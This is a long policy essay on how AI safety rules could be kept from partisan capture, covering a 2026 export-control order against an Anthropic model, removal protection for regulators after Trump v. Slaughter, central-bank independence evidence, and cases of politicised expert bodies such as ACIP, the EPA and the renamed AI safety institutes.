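Supporters of the order see it as a justified security response. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of this view. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's account. Sacks said that a credible partner of both the administration and Anthropic had shown a serious bypass, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In his account, the administration used export controls as a last resort.

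Others see the order as hostility towards one company. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. But Anthropic publicly called the order a "misunderstanding", which would make it an honest error.

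Most of the evidence that would distinguish these readings is in government files. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, several of which bear directly on which reading is correct (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

| What one would want to know | Supports the security reading | Supports the hostility reading | What is public |
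|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials test rival models by the same standard? | They did, and Fable was more dangerous | They tested only Fable, or ignored equal results | Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its small Haiku 4.5 |
| Did they ask Anthropic to fix the fault first? | They explained the fault and allowed time to fix it | They gave no real chance | Sacks says Anthropic refused; Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
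| How did they treat the next powerful model? | With similar caution | With no restrictions | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request |
| What did they want in return for lifting the controls? | Security measures | Concessions in the Pentagon dispute | The reported conditions all concern security |

The end of the episode fits the security reading fairly well. The reported conditions were about the risk, and the government was cautious about OpenAI's model too, although it made a request in that case and issued an order in Anthropic's. The beginning is harder to explain that way, because a worldwide ban that also covered Anthropic's foreign engineers would have kept some of the people best able to fix the fault from working on it.

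Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said other agencies had not formally reviewed it (S&P Global 2026) and that the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A CAISI test before 12 June that found a serious and unusual danger would largely vindicate Lutnick. If nobody compared Fable with its rivals before the order, either haste or hostility could explain it, and the messages between officials from 9 to 12 June would be the best evidence of which did.

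The comparison with rivals would matter less under the House bill than one might expect. Its weapons provision covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", which suggests that an ability every chatbot shares does not count. But its exclusion for public information covers only information that people can find outside a foundation model, which suggests that rival chatbots are irrelevant. An interpreter would have to decide which clause governs, and then whether a few software flaws could plausibly lead to 51 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

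Even on the hostile reading, the order was not a partisan expansion. Help with cyberattacks is the kind of harm a safety floor would cover, and the Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, concedes that another administration might have done the same. The abuse would be enforcing a widely shared limit against only a disfavoured company. The three marks don't catch selective enforcement, because it adds nothing to the floor. The reversal test does catch it, since few Republicans would want a Democratic Secretary of Commerce to be able to switch off a Republican donor's best model with a private letter on a Friday evening. The FRONTIER Act would rule out such orders outside its emergency procedure.

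### Whether "partisan" is itself a partisan label

People accused of partisan expansion can reply that the accusation is partisan. Suppose a new danger is real, but one party denies it because the companies responsible are among its donors. Support for adding the danger to the floor will then depend on which party governs, and that party can cite the disagreement it created as proof that the danger is "political". The test of whether identifying a harm means taking sides has the same weakness, because a party can start a dispute about almost any fact.

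This is a good objection to using the party mark alone, so the definition requires all three marks. The procedural mark is harder to manipulate. People who disagree about whether election misinformation kills can still agree about whether Congress amended the law, whether an agency published its proposal and whether it answered the comments.

The reaction to the June order gives this some support. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked what standard the department had used, whether it had followed the notice procedure in the export-control statute, and who would decide when to restore access. They did not say whether Fable was safe. Kessler faced sceptical questions from both parties in July, and Stan describes a coalition of left and right that wants the review framework published. This is a small sample, and two of the four letter-writers, Obernolte and Franklin, were about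 to sponsor a bill with its own procedure. But the same people would probably not agree so easily on a list of dangerous model behaviours.

People can disagree about what the procedure requires. The four members cited a provision that they thought might require review by other agencies, and Kessler said the law required no such review. A party with enough votes can also follow every step and still write its own values into the floor, as the Chinese authorities did without needing any votes. If a bare majority can change the floor, following the procedure therefore doesn't show that a change is nonpartisan. The main protection is a rule that requires votes from both parties.

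## Expert agencies and the argument from independence

Requiring votes from both parties protects the text of a floor, but a president who cannot change the text can still choose the people who interpret it. One remedy is to give interpretive authority to an expert agency whose leaders have removal protection. The argument for doing so goes as follows:

1. Whether an AI system is safe is mostly a question for experts.
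2. Experts resist short-term political pressure if politicians cannot dismiss them at will.
3. The law can stop politicians from dismissing them at will.
4. An expert agency with removal protection will therefore hold the floor steady.

The claim about expertise holds for questions of fact, but not for questions of scope or threshold. Legislators can make the claim more plausible by settling scope and threshold themselves, as the FRONTIER Act partly does by listing the harms.

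### Time inconsistency and credible commitment

The case for insulating officials comes largely from economics. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can announce the best available policy and later have good reason to abandon it, a problem now known as time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will never build flood defences there. But if people build houses there, protecting the houses becomes better than letting them flood. Builders foresee this and ignore the announcement.

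Economists usually illustrate the problem with inflation. Surprise inflation can briefly reduce unemployment, because workers and firms agreed wages when they expected lower prices. Suppose a government wants to minimise

loss = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation in per cent and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The number a measures how much the government dislikes inflation, and b measures how much it gains from a surprise. People form their expectations first. The government then does best by raising inflation until the extra harm, aπ, equals the extra gain, b, so it chooses π = b/a. But people can work this out too, so they expect b/a and nobody is surprised. If a is 1 and b is 4, the country gets 4% inflation, no extra jobs and a loss of 8. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be 0.

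In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker with an a of 2 would choose 2% inflation, which cuts the loss to 2 by the public's measure. But such a banker does too little for employment after an unexpected shock, such as a jump in oil prices. Rogoff concluded that the banker should care more about inflation than the public does, but not only about inflation.

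A safety floor has a similar problem. A government may announce that it will block any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, hoping that developers will spend years building good controls. Then, a few months before an election, a company finishes a model worth billions of dollars but with poor controls. The president may prefer to let it through, and developers who expect this will spend less on controls. An official who fears catastrophes more than the president does, and whom the president cannot dismiss, makes the announcement more credible. Rogoff's drawback also applies, because such an official, like the risk-averse verifier in the earlier example, may block a model that the public would think worth the risk.

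The political scientist Giandomenico Majone extended this reasoning to regulators in the 1990s. Elected governments cannot bind their successors, so companies have little reason to trust their long-term promises. An independent regulator can make those promises more believable. But Majone thought this justified delegation only for policies that could benefit nearly everyone. He wanted elected politicians to make choices that help one group at another's expense. On this view, an independent agency could stop models from helping terrorists, but should not decide what counts as a politically neutral answer.

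### The central-bank evidence

Economists have tested these ideas most thoroughly on central banks. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and scored each country's central bank for independence. The score was an average of two indexes that other economists had compiled from the banks' founding laws (Parkin 2012, *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes*). One reflected who has the final say over monetary policy, whether government officials sit on the bank's board and who appoints its members. The other counted the yes answers to eight questions, such as whether the governor's term is longer than five years.

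Alesina and Summers then plotted the scores against each country's economic record. The textbook version of their plot, Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, uses average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. There was little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence seemed to lower inflation without obvious economic harm.

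Two other economists, Charles Carlstrom and Timothy Fuerst, put the same scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated that each extra 10 points went with 0.65 percentage points less inflation. By their estimate, a country with a score of 0 would have inflation of 9.5% a year, and one with a score of 100 would have 3%. A later analysis of 59 studies also found that independent central banks deliver lower inflation.

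But these figures may not show that independence caused the low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review for members of Congress, sets out two objections. Causation may run the other way, because countries that want stable prices set up independent banks. Or a powerful group of voters or businesses that dislikes inflation may be responsible for both the independent bank and the low inflation. Germany is the obvious example, since many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923.

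Germany also has a lot of influence on the results. In the first study of this kind, in 1978, Parkin and Robin Bade found significantly lower inflation only in the two of their 12 countries with the most independent central banks, Germany and Switzerland. Inflation in both averaged about 5% a year in the 1970s, compared with more than 12% in Britain and Italy. The finding therefore rests on two countries, which is not much evidence for a general law about institutions.

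An even bigger problem for the argument is that removal protection may not have been the part of independence that mattered. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the results seemed to come from rules that let a central bank refuse to finance government deficits, while insulating its board from politics had a negligible effect. But in one study that Parkin reviews, political independence was associated with lower inflation in the 1970s, though not in the 1980s.

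Legal independence can also differ from independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better indicator. Governors lasted an average of 33 years in Iceland and 13 months in Argentina, according to figures Parkin cites from Cukierman's work. Later researchers with more data, however, found an effect of legal independence in developing countries. Still, a rule against dismissing officials does little good if governments can remove them in other ways.

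### Why safety is harder to measure than inflation

Parkin also found that central banks with an official inflation target lowered inflation whether or not they were independent. This suggests that a clear public target may cause some of the fall in inflation that people credit to independence. A bank with a 2% target can choose its interest rates but not its goal. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so politicians of every party can see whether the bank has missed its target.

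A safety agency has no such number. Suppose one agency keeps the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another lets it rise to 3%. The careful agency has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one 74%. If someone initially thought an agency was equally likely to be either, ten years without a catastrophe would make them only 55% confident that it was the careful one. Too much caution is also hard to detect, because nobody can count the patients whom a blocked model would have saved.

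Officials can publish other measures, such as how often a model helps novices complete a step in making a pathogen. But they have to choose which tests to run and how to weigh the results, so a partisan official could change the measure as well as the policy.

The economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer pointed out in 1994 that a central bank with a strict inflation target is in one sense less independent, because it cannot choose its own goal. The same restriction is useful for an agency that interprets a safety floor. An agency that may act against any serious risk to "public health or safety", the wording in Mark Warner's Senate bill, would in effect choose its own goal, and removal protection would then shield that choice from voters. The House bill's narrower definition would leave an agency less room to choose its own goal.

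### Bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift

Lawmakers who create an agency fear that it will depart from the aims of the law (bureaucratic drift) and that a later majority will redirect it without changing the law (coalitional drift).

Matthew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in the late 1980s why bureaucratic drift is hard to reverse. In a simple example, the House wants a strictness of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the president wants 5 and the Senate wants 6, and they pass a law set at 5. The agency then enforces it at 6. The House and the president want to correct this, but the Senate refuses because it now has what it wanted. If the agency had moved to 4 instead, the House would have blocked the correction. The agency can therefore choose anything from 4 to 6 without new legislation overriding it.

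Their remedy was to control the agency in advance through its procedures. Congress can make officials publish their proposals, answer comments and produce evidence before they act. The groups that Congress wanted to protect then get early warning and a chance to object, and politicians can step in before the agency has settled on a policy.

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that politicians who can intervene in an agency's work today can later be replaced. If Congress keeps an agency responsive through budgets, hearings and dismissals, the next majority inherits those tools and may use them for the opposite purpose. Removing the tools would prevent this, but then no one could use them to correct an agency that strays from its mandate.

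| Feature of the agency | Bureaucratic drift | Coalitional drift |
|---|---|---|
| The president can dismiss its head at will | Less likely | More likely |
| Its leaders have long terms with removal protection | More likely | Less likely |
| Congress sets its budget every year | Less likely | More likely |
| It lives on fees from industry | More likely | Less likely |
| The statute defines its task in detail | Less likely | Less likely |

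Of the features in the table, only a detailed statute reduces both kinds of drift, but it also becomes outdated fastest. It would keep election misinformation out of the floor but might also exclude the faulty hospital model from proposal (c).

Coalitional drift is probably the greater danger for a floor that should hold whichever party governs, because American voters change the governing party often. That is a reason to accept some insulation. But bureaucratic drift could also lead to partisan expansion if most of the agency's experts shared the same politics, and an election could then do little to correct them.

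Having members from both parties does not by itself prevent a commission from adopting a partisan reading of a safety floor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five seats. No more than three members may belong to one party, and their seven-year terms end at different times. Three members of the same party can still outvote the other two. The minority can warn the public about a partisan reading but cannot stop it unless the law requires a larger majority.

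### Humphrey's Executor and Slaughter

The argument from independence also depends on the law allowing removal protection. US law allowed it for 91 years. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, in 1933 without citing any of the causes the statute required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts, in a "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" role, and exercised no part of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this model.

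In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. The president must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use this power, he reasoned, or voters could not hold the president responsible for what they do. He cited a debate in the first Congress in 1789 and a 1926 ruling about a postmaster. He noted that the FTC today writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them on behalf of the United States. Roberts considered all of this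 executive, so he concluded that the president could dismiss the FTC's members at will.

Roberts also argued that officials in independent agencies are often no freer from politics, because those who do not depend on the president come to depend more on Congress. This is close to Horn and Shepsle's point, since a new majority in Congress can redirect an agency through its budget and hearings even if the president cannot remove its leaders.

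Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. She accepted that accountability to the president matters, but argued that stability, expertise and impartiality do too, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance them. Her examples of work that Congress had kept at a distance from party politics included nuclear energy and chemical hazards, which resemble AI safety more than most of the FTC's work does.

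She also pointed out that other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, a president can get around a balanced-membership rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can end a seven-year term at any time. The FTC had only two members left when she wrote.

Another of Sotomayor's points counts against the argument from independence. To show that the FTC had always been accountable, she wrote that nobody could seriously doubt that its priorities shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. Presidents chose its chair and influenced its budget even while its members had removal protection. An agency can change its priorities without changing how it reads its statute, but the FTC's record suggests that removal protection slows political change more than it prevents it.

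### The Federal Reserve exception

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Supreme Court (2026) treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. They did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether Trump could dismiss her for it after a fair procedure.

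The majority also held that the governors' removal protection is constitutional. Roberts's account of its origins resembles the economists' theory of commitment. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, and realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to someone else. The early national banks were independent of the president, and Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as their successor.

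Sotomayor asked why this reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. The majority answered with history, which is little help to an AI regulator because no eighteenth-century Congress created a similar agency. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

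Congress probably could not avoid *Slaughter* by putting the Federal Reserve in charge of the safety floor. In a footnote, Roberts declined to endorse giving the Fed any new regulatory powers that have little connection with monetary policy.

### What remains for a US AI regulator

An American agency with authority to interpret a safety floor would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*. It would write rules for developers and perhaps stop them from releasing models, and Roberts considers such work executive. A president could therefore dismiss its head for refusing to treat political bias as a safety defect, or for trying to block a model made by a political ally.

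Congress might not be able to protect the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security from dismissal, even though the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this officer. Officials who work under a department head are usually "inferior officers", and the justices have let Congress protect some of them. But before *Slaughter* they described this exception as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role, as Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, and the Under Secretary would write the detailed rules. *Slaughter* also left it unclear how much of the exception survives. Even if the Under Secretary were protected, the power to suspend a model in an emergency would belong to the Secretary, whom the president can already dismiss.

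Congress has more freedom to protect experts from removal if they only investigate and advise. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and that not every office carries executive power. Protected experts could therefore test a model and publish their findings, while a removable official decided how to respond. This would make a partisan safety determination easier to recognise, though a president could still ignore the findings.

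The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission had five members, with no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to make a safety determination. The president's party could not then expand the floor alone. If the president dismissed the two opposition members, the remaining three still could not act.

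That would protect well against partisan expansion, but a president who wanted to weaken the floor might welcome a commission that cannot act. Much would depend on whether developers need the commission's approval to release a model. If they may release it unless the commission objects, an empty commission leaves the floor unenforced. If they need approval first, they cannot release new models while the commission is empty, and they would soon press the president to fill the seats. Requiring approval protects the floor better, but it would also let one party block harmless models by refusing to vote for them.

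Restoring the old balance by statute would be difficult. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned in a separate opinion that Congress can give power to an agency by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because presidents will veto the attempt. Members of Congress who would trust an independent AI agency with broad powers should therefore ask whether they would trust every future president with them.

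A constitutional amendment would avoid the problem. *Slaughter* limits what Congress can do by ordinary law, so an amendment that entrenched a safety floor could also create a commission with removal protection. But anyone with enough support to pass such an amendment could also write a fairly detailed floor, which would leave the commission less to interpret.

### The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

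The two best-known government AI bodies in Europe are no more independent of the executive than an American agency after *Slaughter*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in 2024 inside its department for digital policy. The Office has no separate legal personality, and its head is a Commission official. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission itself the power to supervise and fine developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission relies on the Office to do the work.

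The Commission itself has some protection from outside political pressure. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government, so an election in France or Germany does not directly change who interprets the AI Act. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but only with two-thirds of the votes cast. These rules do not protect the AI Office from the Commission's own politics. If commissioners wanted a more lenient reading of the Act during trade talks with the United States, the Office's staff would have no independent legal status to help them resist.

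EU law also makes a fully independent AI regulator hard to create. Since the *Meroni* ruling of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much open-ended discretion EU institutions can hand to separate agencies. But as in the United States, the central bank has the strongest legal protection. The treaties guarantee the European Central Bank's independence, and every member state must agree to change them.

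The UK AI Security Institute is weaker in law than the AI Office. The government set it up in 2023 as part of its science and technology department, without an Act of Parliament, so ministers can redirect or close it without Parliament's approval. Its researchers test advanced models and publish some of their findings, but they cannot order a company to withdraw a model, so the Institute has no interpretive authority that independence from ministers would protect.

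Parliament could give an expert agency powers and protect its leaders from removal. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a ruling like *Slaughter* is not a danger in Britain. But for the same reason, the next government could repeal the protection with a simple majority.

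## How expert bodies become politicised

An expert body is politicised when its findings depend more on what somebody wants them to be than on the evidence. A government rarely has to abolish a body to get different answers from it, because ministers can appoint other experts, dismiss the current ones, cut their funding, keep a question off their agenda or edit what they write. Experts can also politicise a body themselves by using their standing to support a political cause.

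### Choosing the experts

Whoever appoints a panel can influence its advice without instructing it, for example by adopting an eligibility rule that sounds neutral. On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, Donald Trump's first head of the EPA, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's scientific advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years, and that people who depended on the agency's money could not advise it independently. But scientists who worked for the companies the EPA regulates could stay, so the rule mostly kept out academics.

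In February 2020 a federal judge in New York rejected Pruitt's rule because the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its long-standing practice of letting grant holders serve. An appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency on similar grounds in April, and in June the EPA said it would not appeal the New York decision. By then the rule had influenced appointments for more than two years.

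One of the committees advises on the legal limit for fine particles in the air. In 2019 most of its members recommended keeping the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and the EPA kept it. In March 2021 Michael Regan, Joe Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed the whole committee and the agency's larger Science Advisory Board. Most members of the new committee recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and in 2024 the EPA adopted 9. New studies had come out since 2019, so the change of members may not explain all of the difference. In January 2025 Trump's officials dismissed the members of both bodies.

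An outsider can look for two signs of politicised appointments. One is a conflict-of-interest rule that excludes people with one kind of funding but not another. The other is advice that changes when the members change but the evidence does not.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Its recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers cover. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, and two days later named the first replacements. He said conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for vaccines. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, and that without the dismissals Trump could not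 have chosen a majority until 2028.

The new committee soon changed its advice. In June 2025 it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative, and in September it stopped recommending routine Covid vaccination. In December it voted 8 to 3 that parents should decide whether to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B when the mother tests negative for the virus. Kennedy also removed representatives of outside medical organisations from the working groups that review evidence for the committee.

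On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee. He cited discussions with health officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March the district judge Brian Murphy, a Biden appointee, suspended the new schedule and the committee's three votes and blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such panels to be "fairly balanced". Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines, including two recent appointees whose qualifications he had assumed. He noted that selecting members had historically taken about two years, while Kennedy's process took less than four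 months. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and a wide range of research and clinical experience.

The government appealed only the part of the order that blocked its appointees, not the parts that suspended the schedule and the votes. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the appeal judges doubted at a hearing on 6 October whether Murphy had justified blocking the 13 appointees. Their doubts have some basis, because Murphy had found fault with the expertise of only nine of the appointees. He objected to the rest because of how Kennedy chose them.

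The committee has not met since the March ruling. By November it had still made no recommendations on a measles outbreak or the winter's respiratory vaccines. Rochelle Walensky, who ran the CDC under Biden, complained about this in *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), an article in IDSA Reporter, which is published by one of the groups that sued. The government also gave the committee a new charter in June, with a narrower role in recommending vaccines. Medical societies now publish their own recommendations, but they lack the resources to replace the committee.

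Murphy could stop an unlawful panel from acting, but he could not replace it with a working one. Similarly, if a court blocked the members of an AI panel for most of a year, developers might release several generations of models before anyone could determine whether those models met the safety floor.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is probably the closest existing model for an AI regulator that approves products before use. It has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to one party. On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its Democrats, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* made such dismissals much harder to challenge.

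A dismissal also influences the people who keep their jobs. In September 2025 two of the remaining commissioners, both Democrats, told a Senate committee that they thought the president might dismiss them if they held up a reactor over safety. An official who worries about this may approve a doubtful design without being asked, which leaves no written instruction for a journalist or a court to find.

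Three weeks before dismissing Hanson, Trump signed an executive order requiring the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. He complained that the commission tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the harm of having too little nuclear power. This was a view about how much risk to accept, which an elected president is entitled to hold.

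But the order also dealt with a question of fact. The NRC assumes that the harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small, which is the assumption Weinberg said would take eight billion mice to test. Scientists disagree about it, and a regulator could reasonably review it. Trump's order told the commission to reconsider the assumption, but the same order declared that such models lacked a sound scientific basis. A commissioner who kept the assumption after reviewing the evidence would be contradicting a president who had just dismissed a colleague.

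Congress had already pushed the NRC in a similar direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. The Act required the commission to change its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, but it left the commission to assess the health effects of radiation.

### Money, agendas and edited drafts

A budget cut can stop experts from studying a question. In 1996 Congress took $2.6 million from the CDC's centre for injury research, exactly what the centre had spent on firearm research the year before. It also banned the centre from using its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The ban did not cover research, but officials worried about losing more money and stopped nearly all firearm research. Congress did not fund the subject again until the 2020 budget. A cut that matches the cost of one unwelcome project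 is good evidence of political pressure. A general cut is harder to interpret, because governments cut budgets for many reasons.

Officials can also block a finding by refusing to receive it. In December 2007 the EPA emailed the White House its conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger the public. White House officials knew what the email contained and left it unopened, and the EPA did not issue the finding while George W. Bush was president. An AI testing centre could face a similar problem if it found a dangerous capability but couldn't publish until a minister's office acknowledged the report. A legal deadline for publication would make this tactic much less useful.

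Editing an expert report leaves better evidence of political interference, if somebody keeps the drafts. Philip Cooney, a former oil-industry lobbyist on George W. Bush's staff, added words to government climate reports that made the science seem less certain. In one draft he changed "difficult" to "extremely difficult" in a sentence about attributing ecological changes to the climate. *The New York Times* published his edits in June 2005, and he resigned within days. Such changes could matter a lot in a report on an AI model, where "some evidence of assistance" and "no conclusive evidence of assistance" may describe the same test.

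### The endangerment finding

The EPA's most important recent reversal did not depend on rewriting the science. Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation* recounts that in 2007 the Supreme Court told the agency to decide whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, and either regulate emissions from new vehicles or give a valid scientific reason for not doing so. In 2009 the EPA found that the gases do endanger the public, and this endangerment finding became the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars and trucks.

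On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding and all of those limits. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives two reasons: that the Clean Air Act does not let the agency regulate vehicles to address global climate change, and that the limits were futile because they could not materially affect the problem. Neither reason requires the EPA to deny that greenhouse gases are warming the planet.

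The EPA had first tried a more scientific argument. Its 2025 proposal drew on a draft report by the Climate Working Group, five researchers whom the Department of Energy had brought together. In a July 2026 court filing, opponents of the repeal called them a "cherry-picked group of climate skeptics" and pointed out that a federal court had found that the group violated transparency law. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), a lawyer and blogger who supports the repeal, counts the five among the top people in the field. The EPA said its final rule did not rely on their report.

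Seventeen health and environmental organisations filed the first lawsuit on 18 February, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), and many states and cities also sued. By mid-August the court had not scheduled arguments on whether the repeal was lawful. Most of the challengers had asked for a 30-day pause in July, saying that the EPA had based its futility argument on a new analysis without giving the public a chance to comment on it.

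An official could weaken an AI safety floor in the same way. Under the House bill, the official could accept every test showing that a model helps people make pathogens, but still decide that the help is "publicly available" and therefore outside the definition. The official might also argue that blocking an American model is futile if a Chinese company offers a similar one for download. Rules that protect scientists from interference would not stop the official from using either argument, since neither requires interfering with a scientist.

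### Experts who take sides

In June 2020 more than 1,000 American health professionals signed an open letter supporting mass protests against racism as vital to public health. Their profession had spent months telling people to avoid crowds, and the signatories refused to extend the same tolerance to protests against lockdowns, although a virus spreads the same way whatever the crowd believes. They could have estimated how many infections the protests would lead to, and argued separately that the cause was worth it. Instead they presented a political judgement as a medical one, which gave conservatives a reason to discount the medical advice too.

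The economist Floyd Zhang measured a similar effect in an experiment published in 2023. The scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and randomly assigned them to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. He then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and offered them its articles on how well Covid vaccines worked.

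Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its articles fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate. *Nature*'s editors replied that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it.

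Because Zhang assigned participants at random, the endorsement probably caused the loss of trust. But an endorsement is far more openly political than anything a safety agency would normally publish, and Zhang measured reactions minutes after people read about it, so the effect may have faded. He also did not test how people react when an expert body makes a contested decision that is within its job. The experiment still suggests that if an AI agency declared election misinformation a catastrophic risk, Republicans might not listen when it later warned them about a biological weapon.

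Expert bodies that overreach can also provoke retaliation. Two years before Congress cut the money for gun research, a senior CDC official told *The Washington Post* that he wanted Americans to see guns as dirty and deadly, as they had come to see cigarettes. Supporters of gun rights cited such remarks as proof that the agency's research was a campaign against guns.

### The renamed AI institutes

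The two leading government institutes for testing AI models lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On 14 February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

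Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. A biased system can harm people when it helps decide who gets a loan or whom the police stop. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the AI Security Institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

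In the United States, Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. He said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers and its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks include looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

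The bigger change had come in March, when the institute's parent agency sent new terms to the outside researchers who work with it. The terms no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and they dropped work on tracing where online content comes from. They also introduced reducing "ideological bias" as a priority.

On the evidence so far, neither institute has clearly been hollowed out. Most of what they dropped is either politically disputed or other regulators' responsibility, and a short safety floor would leave it out too. Both still test for the most serious dangers. CAISI, for example, examined Anthropic's safeguards around the time of the June 2026 export-control order.

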